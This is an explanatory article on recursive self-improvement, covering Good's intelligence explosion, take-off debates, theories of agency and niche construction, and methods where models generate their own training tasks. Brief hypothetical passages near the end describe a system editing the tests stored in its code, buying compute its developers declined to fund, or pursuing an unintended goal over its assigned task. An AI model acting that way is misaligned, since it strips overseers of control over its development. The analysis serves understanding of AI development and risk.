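# Recursive self-improvement: when an AI system sets the conditions of its own development

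## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes catches more spam, but this does not help it learn faster. Improving an AI system that could do AI research, however, might also make it a better researcher. Scientists have discussed this possibility since the 1950s, for most of that time only as speculation. As of 2026, it is a research field with its own surveys and benchmarks, and the phrase now covers several different processes.

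### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind and make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

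Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's work of 1959. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine costing perhaps $100 million that people would use to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had seen before, not necessarily growth without limit. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but considered it unlikely.

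If people have built an ultraintelligent machine, and it was the best they could build, it can probably build something better than itself, because it designs better than they do. But an intelligence explosion requires many such improvements, and the premises don't guarantee that each improved machine will be enough of a better designer to manage the next step. J. S. Hall made a similar point from a more modest starting case. If people can eventually create an AI equal to themselves, that AI could also create its own equal, but it does not follow that either the people or the AI can improve without limit.

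The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit as the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation (recounted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). The thesis lets the argument proceed by induction from the first machine to the *n*th. Without it, each generation might add only half as much as the one before, and the total gain would never exceed twice the first generation's gain.

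The *take-off* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers on AI disagree about how long it would last. In 1959 Good expected "only a very short transition period", because he thought no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near the critical size. That reason has not held up, because machines became useful well before they could design their own successors. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that the company's staff were getting short pieces of code from chatbots from 2023 to 2025.

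The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish, distinguishes a hard take-off, which is abrupt and local, from a soft one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, thinks a hard take-off is more likely. He argues that a self-improving system should either stall or improve explosively, because steady improvement would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The economist Robin Hanson expects improvements to accumulate slowly. Neither view is part of the definition of recursive self-improvement, which could take decades.

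### One name for three processes

Good's ultraintelligent machine designs other machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, restates his proposal as one about machines "smart enough to make themselves smarter". Good had seen in 1962 that a machine could improve itself without designing a successor. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and his remedy was to let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

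In Yudkowsky's version, a single program rewrites its own code. He called a program built for this purpose a *seed AI*. It would need enough general intelligence to understand how it works. He expected human programmers to make nearly all the improvements at first, and the program to make a growing share of them as it became more capable.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The system would choose the experiments, write the training code and train a new model, which would then take over the job. The existing model need not change. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had not reached this point. Anthropic's models could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people, but they were much weaker at choosing goals, and staff still decided which problems mattered and which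 results to trust.

A laboratory made up of people and AI can also speed up its own work. Its staff use this year's models to build better ones, which then help them build the next. Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, treats this as a separate scenario, in which AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. In 2015, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called improvement by such mixed teams "indirect recursive improvement". He was reluctant to call it *self*-improvement because the scientists themselves don't change. His objection is somewhat weaker now that models, which do improve, handle more of the work. It still holds in part, because evidence that a laboratory works faster is weak evidence that a model could produce its successor alone.

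The word "self" is awkward even for a single program, because if the program replaces most of its code from one generation to the next, little of the original remains to benefit. Yampolskiy avoids this problem by describing the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. On that reading, a seed AI and a model that trains its successor are more alike than they seem, since both produce a series of systems with the same goals. But a system whose goals drifted along the way would no longer clearly be improving *itself*.

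### Getting better at getting better

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software by what the changes achieve. Modification is the lowest level, where a program alters its code without working any better, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. The next level is improvement. Genetic algorithms, for instance, vary a set of parameters and keep the variants that score best on a fixed measure. Early gains come easily, later ones are rarer and smaller, and the underlying algorithm stays much the same. Recursive improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Such a system might replace its algorithm with a completely different one several times.

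Yampolskiy's example of a process that looks recursive but soon stops producing improvements is a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into a form that a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges the code to make it run faster. The compiler is itself a program, so it can optimise its own code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass makes it perhaps 20% more efficient, the second adds another 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero.

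The figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is real. An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so the faster compiler applies the same rules as the slow one and finds no improvements that the slow one would miss. The first pass makes most of the improvements those rules can find, later passes make a few more that earlier ones exposed, and then none are left.

Adding hardware does not count as recursive self-improvement either. Almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but buying more of the same hardware does not make it better at improving itself. Yampolskiy argues that the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory to qualify. Good's suggestion of a machine that improves by becoming larger would not qualify on its own.

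Yampolskiy describes a true recursive self-improver as one that escapes diminishing returns, so that its gains keep growing. This makes a forecast part of the definition. A cleaner definition would require only that a round of improvement raise the system's ability to produce later ones, and the size of the later gains could then be measured. A system might become twice as good at research while the remaining problems became three times as hard, so its next gains would be smaller even though its ability had increased.

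People can also disagree about what counts as the thing being improved. The Alignment Forum's wiki classes human progress as self-improvement that is not recursive, because people pass on knowledge while their brains stay the same. But writing, mathematics and computers have made people better at discovery. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether a thinker's tools are part of the thinker. The same question arises for AI systems, because they do much of their work through tools.

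### The update rule

The core of a present-day AI system is a *model*, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The model makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The algorithm repeats this over an enormous number of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The improvement lasts because every later use of the model starts from the new parameters. Training normally doesn't change the training algorithm itself.

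The model acts through a *harness*: code, tools, memory and instructions. Its *environment* is the tasks, rules and surroundings in which it works and in which people train or test it. An *evaluator* decides whether a change counts as an improvement, and may be a proof, a test, another model or a person. The *improver* is the procedure that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, describe a round of improvement with one rule:

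$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, F^{(k)}\right)$$

Here *k* numbers the versions of the system. *X* is whatever the round changes, which may be the model, the harness, the environment or the improver. *F* is feedback, the information about what worked and what went wrong, including the evaluator's verdict. *I* is the improver, which takes the current *X* and the feedback and produces the next *X*.

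For an AI agent that fixes software bugs, *X* might be the written instructions in its harness, and *F* the results of a set of tests. *I* might be a routine that has a model read the failures and rewrite the instructions, then keeps the new version if more tests pass. After fifty rounds the agent may fix many more bugs than it did at the start, but the routine itself hasn't changed. Because *I* is the same for every *k*, the process is repeated ordinary improvement.

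It becomes recursive when the improver is among the things that change:

$$I^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(I^{(k)};\, F^{(k)}\right)$$

The new improver must also be better than the old one at making improvements, since a routine can rewrite itself for the worse. In 1959, Good distinguished learning, which he defined as modifying a procedure in the light of experience to improve it, from "type II" learning, which improves the procedure that does the modifying.

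*I* can also improve indirectly, and Good's argument relies on this. If the improver runs on the model, as it does when a model rewrites its own instructions, a better model may make a better improver even though nobody has changed the routine. Good's premise that machine design is an intellectual activity amounts to claiming that this will happen. It may not, because a model can get better at fixing bugs without getting better at working out why its instructions fail.

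Liu and colleagues argue that a series of stronger agents does not establish that the improver has become stronger. Testing this requires giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what each produces. They report one such comparison for a system called MetaRSI-v1. In the second term of improvement, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the old one added 4.9. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The developers counted the resources used to update the improver separately, which makes the result look somewhat better. The improver had become better in that setting, but gains still shrank from term to term with both the updated and old versions.

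*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a system qualifies if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed system both for later tasks and for further modifications. The survey includes agents that only reorganise their notes on past tasks. Such an agent may well improve, but it would qualify even if it never got better at revising itself. Under the stricter definition, it would count as self-improving, but its self-improvement would still have to be shown to be recursive.

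The rule also leaves open who supplies each of its terms. In the bug-fixing example, people chose the tests, wrote the routine, decided which part of the system could change and paid for the computers. The German news magazine Der Spiegel (2026) says that AI models have so far improved only with external input, such as training data, but that future models might set their own goals and optimise themselves accordingly. Many cases fall between these two. A system might write its own exercises while people mark them, or rewrite its own improver while people set its aims and limit its computing power. In both cases the system improves, but people have decided part of what "better" means and how the change can happen. The rule doesn't specify how much a system must control before its improvement counts as its own doing.

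## Adapting to an environment and setting its conditions

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero became the world's best chess player in nine hours. It learned without any human games, by playing 44 million games against itself, about seven times as many as a standard reference work selects from the whole history of chess. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) uses AlphaZero to illustrate how AI can generate its own training data. But AlphaZero set very few of the conditions under which it improved, since people chose chess for it and the rules of chess determined which moves were legal and who won.

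### Fitting the system to the world, or the world to the system

Adaptation usually means a system changes to fit its surroundings. Training a neural network is adaptation in this sense, because the network changes to fit data and a measure of error that people have chosen.

People can also change the surroundings to fit a machine, which Floridi calls *enveloping*. In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work successfully. A dishwasher has a few simple abilities, which are enough to clean dishes inside the waterproof box engineers built for it but wouldn't be enough at a sink, where a person washes up. Amazon does the same on a larger scale when it designs a whole warehouse around robotic shelves. A more capable machine needs less enveloping.

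In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued that people had been enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it. He warned that they might have to adjust to surroundings that suit their machines. His 2020 abstract for the later article describes the trend as adaptation of the environment to AI "rather than of AI to the environment".

Agency would overtake adaptation in the first sense if a system began to choose what it adapted to. A network that selected its own training examples would still be adapting, but to conditions it had partly set itself.

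A machine might stop relying on people to envelop it in two ways. It might become good enough to work without an environment designed for it. Floridi doubted that household robots were heading this way. He gave the example of TEO, an 80-kilogram humanoid that can iron a shirt once somebody has put it on the ironing board, and he expected box-like ironing machines to do better. Alternatively, the machine might do the enveloping itself. A coding agent would be enveloping its own work if it reorganised files to make them easier to search, or wrote a quick test to run after every change. Only in this second case does the system set conditions, because a robot that could cope with any kitchen would be very adaptable but would not be changing the kitchen to suit itself.

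Neither change would put an end to adaptation. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a mathematical reason. They treat an agent and its environment as two parties that exchange signals: the agent emits actions, *A*, and the environment returns observations, *O*. The agent's *empowerment* is how much its actions can influence what it later observes, and its *plasticity* is how much its observations can influence what it later does. They measure both with *directed information*. This adds up, step by step, how much one sequence so far helps to predict the next item in the other, beyond what the other's own past already reveals. In its simplest form, the law that connects them is

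$$I(A;O) = I(A \to O) + I(O \to A)$$

The left side is all the information that the two sequences share. The first term on the right is the agent's influence on its environment, or its empowerment. The second is the environment's influence on the agent, which is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. The signals can carry only a limited amount of information, so an agent may have to give up some plasticity to gain empowerment, or the reverse.

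On this measure, agency overtakes adaptation when the first term becomes larger than the second. A system can't usefully reduce the second term to zero, because if it stopped responding to its observations, it couldn't find out whether its changes had worked. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent only if it has some of both.

However, the measure doesn't capture whether a system can change the rules of its environment or the way it learns, which matters for self-improvement. In self-play, AlphaZero has a large influence on its environment because its own moves determine nearly everything it observes, but it can't change the rules or the way it learns.

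### What makes a system an agent

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three undemanding criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. It can meet all three without free will or mental states. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. The car meets all three criteria, although the driver chose the destination.

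Floridi and Sanders apply their criteria at a *level of abstraction*, the set of features chosen to describe the system. Whether an AI that learns meets the criteria can depend on this choice. A neural network's rules change during training if the network is described alone, but if the description includes the training algorithm, one fixed rule applies throughout.

Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's tentacle meets the criteria too. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its tentacles. A tentacle controls where it bends when fetching an object, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is cut off. But its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing, so the agency belongs to the octopus. Figà-Talamanca thinks the same is true of AI systems and the people around them. Even if this comparison fails, the three criteria are too weak to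 show that a system sets its own conditions.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. The first is individuality, which means that the system must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. The third is that it must act according to its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a norm, staying warm, but fails the second condition because the mother is providing the warmth. Parkinson's tremors fail the third because, although the person is the source of the movements, they follow no norm.

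Their treatment of asymmetry bears most directly on who sets the conditions:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \subset Q$$

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other, and nothing identifies either as the agent. *Q* stands for all the conditions that govern the interaction, and *p* for the part of *Q* that the agent can change, which it does over some interval *T*. A diver at the edge of a cliff is interacting with solid ground, and by jumping replaces that condition with free fall. After that, gravity determines almost all of the motion, and the dive is physically very like an accidental fall. A gliding bird is also moved mostly by the wind and steers with slight movements. An agent therefore has to change some of the terms on which it and its environment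 interact, and to do so repeatedly, but it need not overpower the environment, and much of *Q* may stay out of its reach.

This suggests that we can think of agency as overtaking adaptation when more and more of *Q* comes within *p*. Barandiaran and colleagues don't propose this. They were writing about how organisms move and feed, and their equations describe an agent while it acts, not the conditions under which it develops.

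Evolutionary biologists have studied those conditions as *niche construction*. The University of St Andrews, in its guide to the subject, defines this as the process by which organisms alter their environment and so modify the natural selection that acts on them and on others. Richard Lewontin held that an organism is both the object of selection and the creator of its conditions. George Williams expressed the older view in 1992, writing that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa". A beaver's dam can outlast the beaver that built it, so later generations can inherit both the dam and the selection pressures that come with it. Biologists call this *ecological inheritance*.

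The guide sets three tests. An organism must significantly change its environment, the change must alter selection, and the organisms affected must evolve detectably in response. The first two tests establish niche construction, and the third establishes that it affected evolution. Similar tests would work for AI. Suppose code from one model ends up in the next model's training data. The first model has changed its successor's environment, but the change matters to development only if the successor turns out different because of it. This could happen without anyone intending it. Niche construction includes the by-products of what organisms do, so it doesn't require agency in the sense of pursuing a goal.

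Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has what they call *functional agency* if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat reacts to temperature but has no model of outcomes and never adapts, so it falls outside the definition. They say a language model has learned associations between prompts and responses and adapts to the current conversation. A robotic gripper can go further by updating its parameters when a grasp fails. Humans reach the highest grade of adaptation because they can evaluate and change how they learn, which comes close to improving the process that improves them.

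But functional agency covers only the choice of means. Miehling and colleagues distinguish it from autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals. Chai and Railton make a similar distinction for current AI agents in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), where they say that people mostly specify the goals, while the agents form sub-goals and carry out plans.

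### Six conditions

A system that improves does so under at least six conditions, and someone or something sets each of them:

- Tasks and data: what the system practises on and learns from.
- Access to its own workings: which parts of itself it can inspect and change.
- Tests: the evaluator and the standard it applies.
- Aims: what the improvement is for.
- Method of improvement: the improver.
- Resources: the computing power, energy, time and money available.

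In the update rule, access limits what can serve as *X*, tasks and tests produce the feedback *F*, and the method is *I*. Aims and resources don't appear in the rule, but aims determine what the tests are meant to measure, and resources determine how many rounds can run. Tests and aims are easy to confuse. For an agent that fixes bugs, the test may be a set of checks its code has to pass, while the aim is software that works for the people who use it.

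The table shows roughly who or what sets each condition in four cases. The language model in the table has finished training and is in ordinary use.

| Condition | Thermostat | Beaver | Trained language model | System that picks its own training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and data | Building and weather | Partly the beaver, through its dam | Developers and users | The system, within a range that people fix |
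| Access to its own workings | None | Very little | None | Indirect, since its choices steer its training |
| Tests | Owner and engineers | Natural selection, which the dam modifies | Developers and users | People, or a checker that people supply |
| Aims | Owner | The beaver, if staying alive counts as its own aim | Developers and users | People |
| Method of improvement | Engineers | Evolution, and some learning | Developers | People |
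| Resources | Owner | Largely the beaver | Developers and users | People |

A thermostat changes its surroundings but doesn't set the conditions of its own development, because the room it warms has no effect on how the next thermostat is designed. Some bees also regulate the temperature of their nests, heating them with their muscles when it is cold and cooling them with drops of water when it is hot. The St Andrews guide counts this as niche construction because it buffers the bees from temperature changes that would otherwise affect selection.

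The language model can still affect the world. *Transforming Agency (2024)* points out that a model without a robot body could not pick up an umbrella, but it could send a message telling someone to take one. With the right tools, it could also close a car's window. These actions change the user's surroundings. They would affect the model's own development only if they fed back into training, and in ordinary use the developers decide whether that happens.

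AlphaZero belongs roughly in the last column, although it chose moves and not whole tasks. Floridi explains that chess let AlphaZero control its own training data because the rules of chess are *constitutive*: they generate every legal move, so a program that has the rules can produce as much genuine chess as it likes. The rules of football only restrain something people could already do, such as kicking a ball about, and they don't determine how the players will move. Data on brain tumours is harder still to generate, because nobody knows the rules that govern their growth. People can therefore hand over the production of training data most completely where the environment is thoroughly enveloped, as AlphaZero's was, because they have already defined the whole world in which the system will practise.

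Still, the gain isn't trivial. Chai and Railton note that AlphaZero's play improved as its developers removed human input. They also mention newer "Absolute Zero" systems that could extend the approach beyond games.

### Improvement and control come apart

Recursive self-improvement doesn't mark the point where agency overtakes adaptation. A beaver sets more of its conditions than any of the machines in the table, but it doesn't improve itself. Its dam changes its habitat. Its descendants may evolve in response, but that happens through natural selection, and beavers don't get better at improving themselves or their offspring.

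Conversely, a program could rewrite its improver many times while people decide its goal, the problems it works on and its computing budget. Such a program might satisfy the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement without setting the conditions of its own development. One example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help.

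Recursive self-improvement and setting the conditions of one's own development overlap, but neither implies the other. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to have some power to change itself or produce a successor, and the improver must get better as a result. This definition involves two of the six conditions, access and method, but requires nothing of the system's aims or resources. AlphaZero shows why access matters. However strong it became, no chess move could alter its training algorithm, so it couldn't use its skill to change the process that produced it.

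The fixed conditions may still determine how far the process goes. A self-rewriting program with a narrow set of problems might run out of useful things to learn, and one with a poor test might get better at the wrong thing. How much each condition matters is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between them.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, separates agency from intelligence even more sharply. He observes that organisms both adapt to their environment and change it, and that bacteria and insects did this long before anything on Earth could reason. Hossaini considers Good's intelligence explosion logically possible but biologically implausible. He worries more about simple machines that gather their own energy and reproduce, which could spread like an invasive species even with very little intelligence. He gives no example of a machine that does both, so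 this is speculation, and it concerns a different danger from an intelligence explosion. It does show that a system could take control of its resources without ever becoming a better designer.

### Whether an algorithm can have its own aims

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would reject much of this discussion because he denies that algorithms are agents. He argues that living things make themselves. A cell produces the proteins and membranes that keep it going, and these allow it to produce more of them. Its first goal is to continue existing, and that goal comes from the cell's own organisation. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, target, data and computing environment from someone else, and it always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation.

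Jaeger grants that an algorithm can have limited autonomy, such as by selecting from a range of tasks or objectives without human intervention, but a designer provided that range. He would presumably say the same of a system that picks its own training tasks. He also doesn't think a larger model would be different, because agency depends on a kind of organisation that computers lack by design. Software is separate from hardware in a computer, whereas the two are inseparable in an organism.

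Jaeger can accept that evolution produced the bacterium and still say that the bacterium's own activity keeps it in existence. This answers the objection that organisms also get their goals from outside because evolution shaped them. Figà-Talamanca defends a similar view against the example of a self-driving car that detours to refuel. The route-planning software preserves the car, and preserves itself only as a side effect.

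Barandiaran and colleagues, on whom Jaeger draws, leave more room for machines, because they require a self-sustaining organisation but don't require it to be alive. They also allow that an individual can take in a norm that began elsewhere, as people do with social norms, provided the individual acts on it and can succeed or fail by it. So an aim that comes from outside a system can still become the system's own.

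A functionalist goes further and holds that a goal's role in a system matters, but the system's material and the goal's origin don't. On Dung's functionalist account in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a system has a goal in the minimal sense if it seeks some state across many situations and if attributing the goal to it helps people predict what it will do. A chess program qualifies, because thinking of it as trying to capture the queen helps people predict its moves, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't seek or maintain any state.

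Dung gives each system an *agency profile* with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). Two systems may be agents in different respects, with no answer to which is more of an agent overall. ChatGPT as Dung describes it scores poorly on autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and language models without extra tools score poorly on efficacy because they only produce text. A harness that lets a model run commands for hours would raise both scores without changing the model.

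Dung holds that a highly autonomous system must learn enough to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. He cites cats, which acquire new preferences during their lives. An algorithm could meet this standard, but a developer who finds that a model has picked up an unintended goal will probably regard the goal as a fault.

The two sides may disagree less about how AI systems behave than they appear to. Suppose a system acquired a lasting goal that nobody intended and pursued it at the expense of its assigned task. Dung could count this as evidence of autonomy, while Jaeger could trace the goal to the instructions and data that people had supplied and still call the system a tool. If Jaeger would say this whatever the system did, his denial of agency is no help in predicting its behaviour. The denial may still matter for responsibility, because it directs attention to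 whoever set the target.

Jaeger's objection also leaves recursive self-improvement possible, since a tool could improve itself towards somebody else's target. He also makes claims about ability, for example that algorithms can't deal with ill-defined problems or create new ways of representing what they know, and these would limit self-improvement if true. According to Chai and Railton, the related belief that algorithms can yield only what people have built or fed into them is increasingly out of date. They add that agents need not have their goals set from outside, since humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans.

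### One crossing or several

None of these works identifies a point at which agency overtakes adaptation, and no such threshold has been established. The crossover is an interpretation that combines Floridi's enveloping, Lewontin's view of organisms and the idea that an agent modulates its coupling with the world.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) makes the best case for a single threshold. It argues that a system with some agent-like qualities differs in kind from an agent, partly because people should treat the two differently: we rely on machines, but we may trust an agent with responsibilities. In the paper's model, an agent's history, possible actions and environment always influence its goals and actions, which in turn change all three. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet this threshold, but that developers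 might build an agent by combining existing designs.

This loop resembles the crossover because the agent helps create the conditions that shape it. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard examples of agents are humans and higher animals, and a cat can't access its own workings or control how cats improve. Even if agency has a threshold, a system could pass it while others still set several of the six conditions.

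Separate crossings describe the cases better, and each comes in degrees. For example, a system might choose exercises from a list that people wrote, write new exercises of a given type, or decide which subject to learn next. Gaining control of one condition may also give a system control of others. A system that can edit all its own code can edit any test stored in that code. One that controls enough money can buy computing power and try ways to improve itself that its developers had declined to pay for. The order in which a system gains control of these conditions could therefore matter a good deal.

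The answer also depends on where one draws the line around the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something has agency depends on choices like this one. A laboratory as a whole already sets most of its own conditions, since its staff and models choose the tasks, write the tests and decide how to use the computers. The model alone sets far fewer. If the staff let the model choose its training tasks, the model controls more, but the laboratory as a whole controls the same things as before. Anyone who claims that a system has begun to set its own conditions has to specify which system they mean and use the same boundary before and after the change.

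## Generating its own tasks and training environments

The first of the six conditions is tasks and data, or what a system practises on. Developers have a practical reason to let a system generate its own, because people can write only so many good exercises and a fixed set stops being useful once the system has mastered it. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that major AI laboratories have weighed spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. A system that made new exercises as it improved would not run out so easily, but the exercises would have to stay solvable and hard enough to teach it something.

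### Finding the learner's limit

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt, in which an algorithm evolved obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trained a neural network to walk each one. The courses ranged from flat ground to mixtures of gaps, stumps and rough terrain. The algorithm kept a new course if the walkers seemed likely to master it after some practice. It also occasionally tried networks on courses other than their own, because a way of walking learned on one course might be a better starting point on another.

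POET produced and solved courses that the same training method could not solve, either from scratch or through a curriculum that led up to them gradually. Wang and colleagues found that transfers between courses were essential, which suggests that the best preparation for a hard task may be one that looks quite different. They also argued that playing against ever-stronger opponents, as AlphaZero does, is not enough by itself, since an agent trained only to push rivals off a pedestal will not learn to write poetry, however good the rivals get. But POET's courses varied only in the ways its designers had allowed, and a follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledged that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

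POET also relied on a score threshold, chosen by hand, to discard unsuitable courses. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the threshold with a measure called *regret*. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. One builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then a series of blocks. The other two, the learner and a second agent, try to solve it. The builder's reward is

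$$\text{Regret}^{\theta} = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here *θ* is the layout of the maze, *π^A* is the second agent's way of acting and *π^P* is the learner's. *U* is the return, the total reward an agent collects in that maze. In this example, an agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, averaged over many attempts. The last column shows the builder's reward under minimax training, an older rule that rewards it simply for making the learner fail.

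| Maze | Second agent's return | Learner's return | Regret | Builder's reward under minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| At the learner's limit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Only the third maze is worth training on. In the impossible maze no attempt succeeds, so the training algorithm has no successful behaviour to reinforce. In the trivial maze every attempt succeeds, so there is nothing to correct. In the third maze, which is at the limit of the learner's ability, the learner sometimes succeeds, so the algorithm can reinforce what worked, and the second agent's score of 0.8 is evidence that the learner could do better. Minimax training picks the impossible maze, because 0 is the highest reward in the minimax column. Under regret, the builder no longer gets a reward for a maze once the learner has caught up with the second agent, so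 it has to find a harder one.

However, a maze with zero regret can still be useful. The definition of regret assumes that the second agent is already as good as possible in that maze, but in practice it is still learning too. If neither agent can yet solve a difficult but solvable maze, the regret is zero and the builder has no incentive to propose it.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on human-designed mazes that none of them had trained on. In a labyrinth, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after minimax training and none after training on random layouts. In another maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These success rates are low, but the builder had only a grid, a stock of blocks and a reward, and was never told to make a maze.

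### Problems that a model sets for itself

A language model can write a new problem in words or code, so it has far more to vary than the position of some blocks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Every task concerns a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it, and the model has to supply whichever is missing. It might predict the output, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. One round of training goes roughly like this:

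1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a program and an input. (For the third type of task, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.)
2. Python, an ordinary programming language, runs the program. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The output from a valid program becomes part of the task, so nobody has to write an answer key.
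3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. A correct solution earns 1. A proposed task earns nothing if the model always solves it or never does, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate.

To start the process, the researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. It had practised only on code, yet most of the gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Its overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

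The results depended on which starting model was used, as well as on its size. On Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, while a method that used human-selected problems added 4.5. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including code, and could not have proposed sensible programs without it.

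Python can check a program's output, but it can't check an arbitrary argument. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without an outside checker. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn. While the Challenger trains, the Solver stays fixed and answers each question ten times. Its most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

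$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. The Challenger then stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and trains the Solver to give the majority answer. The next round starts with the improved Solver.

The two reward rules favour different tasks. A task with a success rate of one in ten earns 0.9 in Absolute Zero but only 0.2 in R-Zero, whose reward is highest at one in two. Avoiding the hardest questions makes sense in R-Zero because *p* measures agreement among the Solver's answers, not their correctness. When the answers are scattered, the question may be badly posed or the most common answer may be wrong. Even at the level of agreement that R-Zero rewards most, five of the ten answers could share a mistake, which the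 Solver would then learn.

According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 42.58 to 49.07, with 5.48 of the 6.49 points gained in the first round. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.51 points, 4.21 of them in the first round. The page also reports a control in which the Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger. The larger model still gained 2.69 points, about half as much as with the trained Challenger, so learning to set better questions accounts for only part of the improvement.

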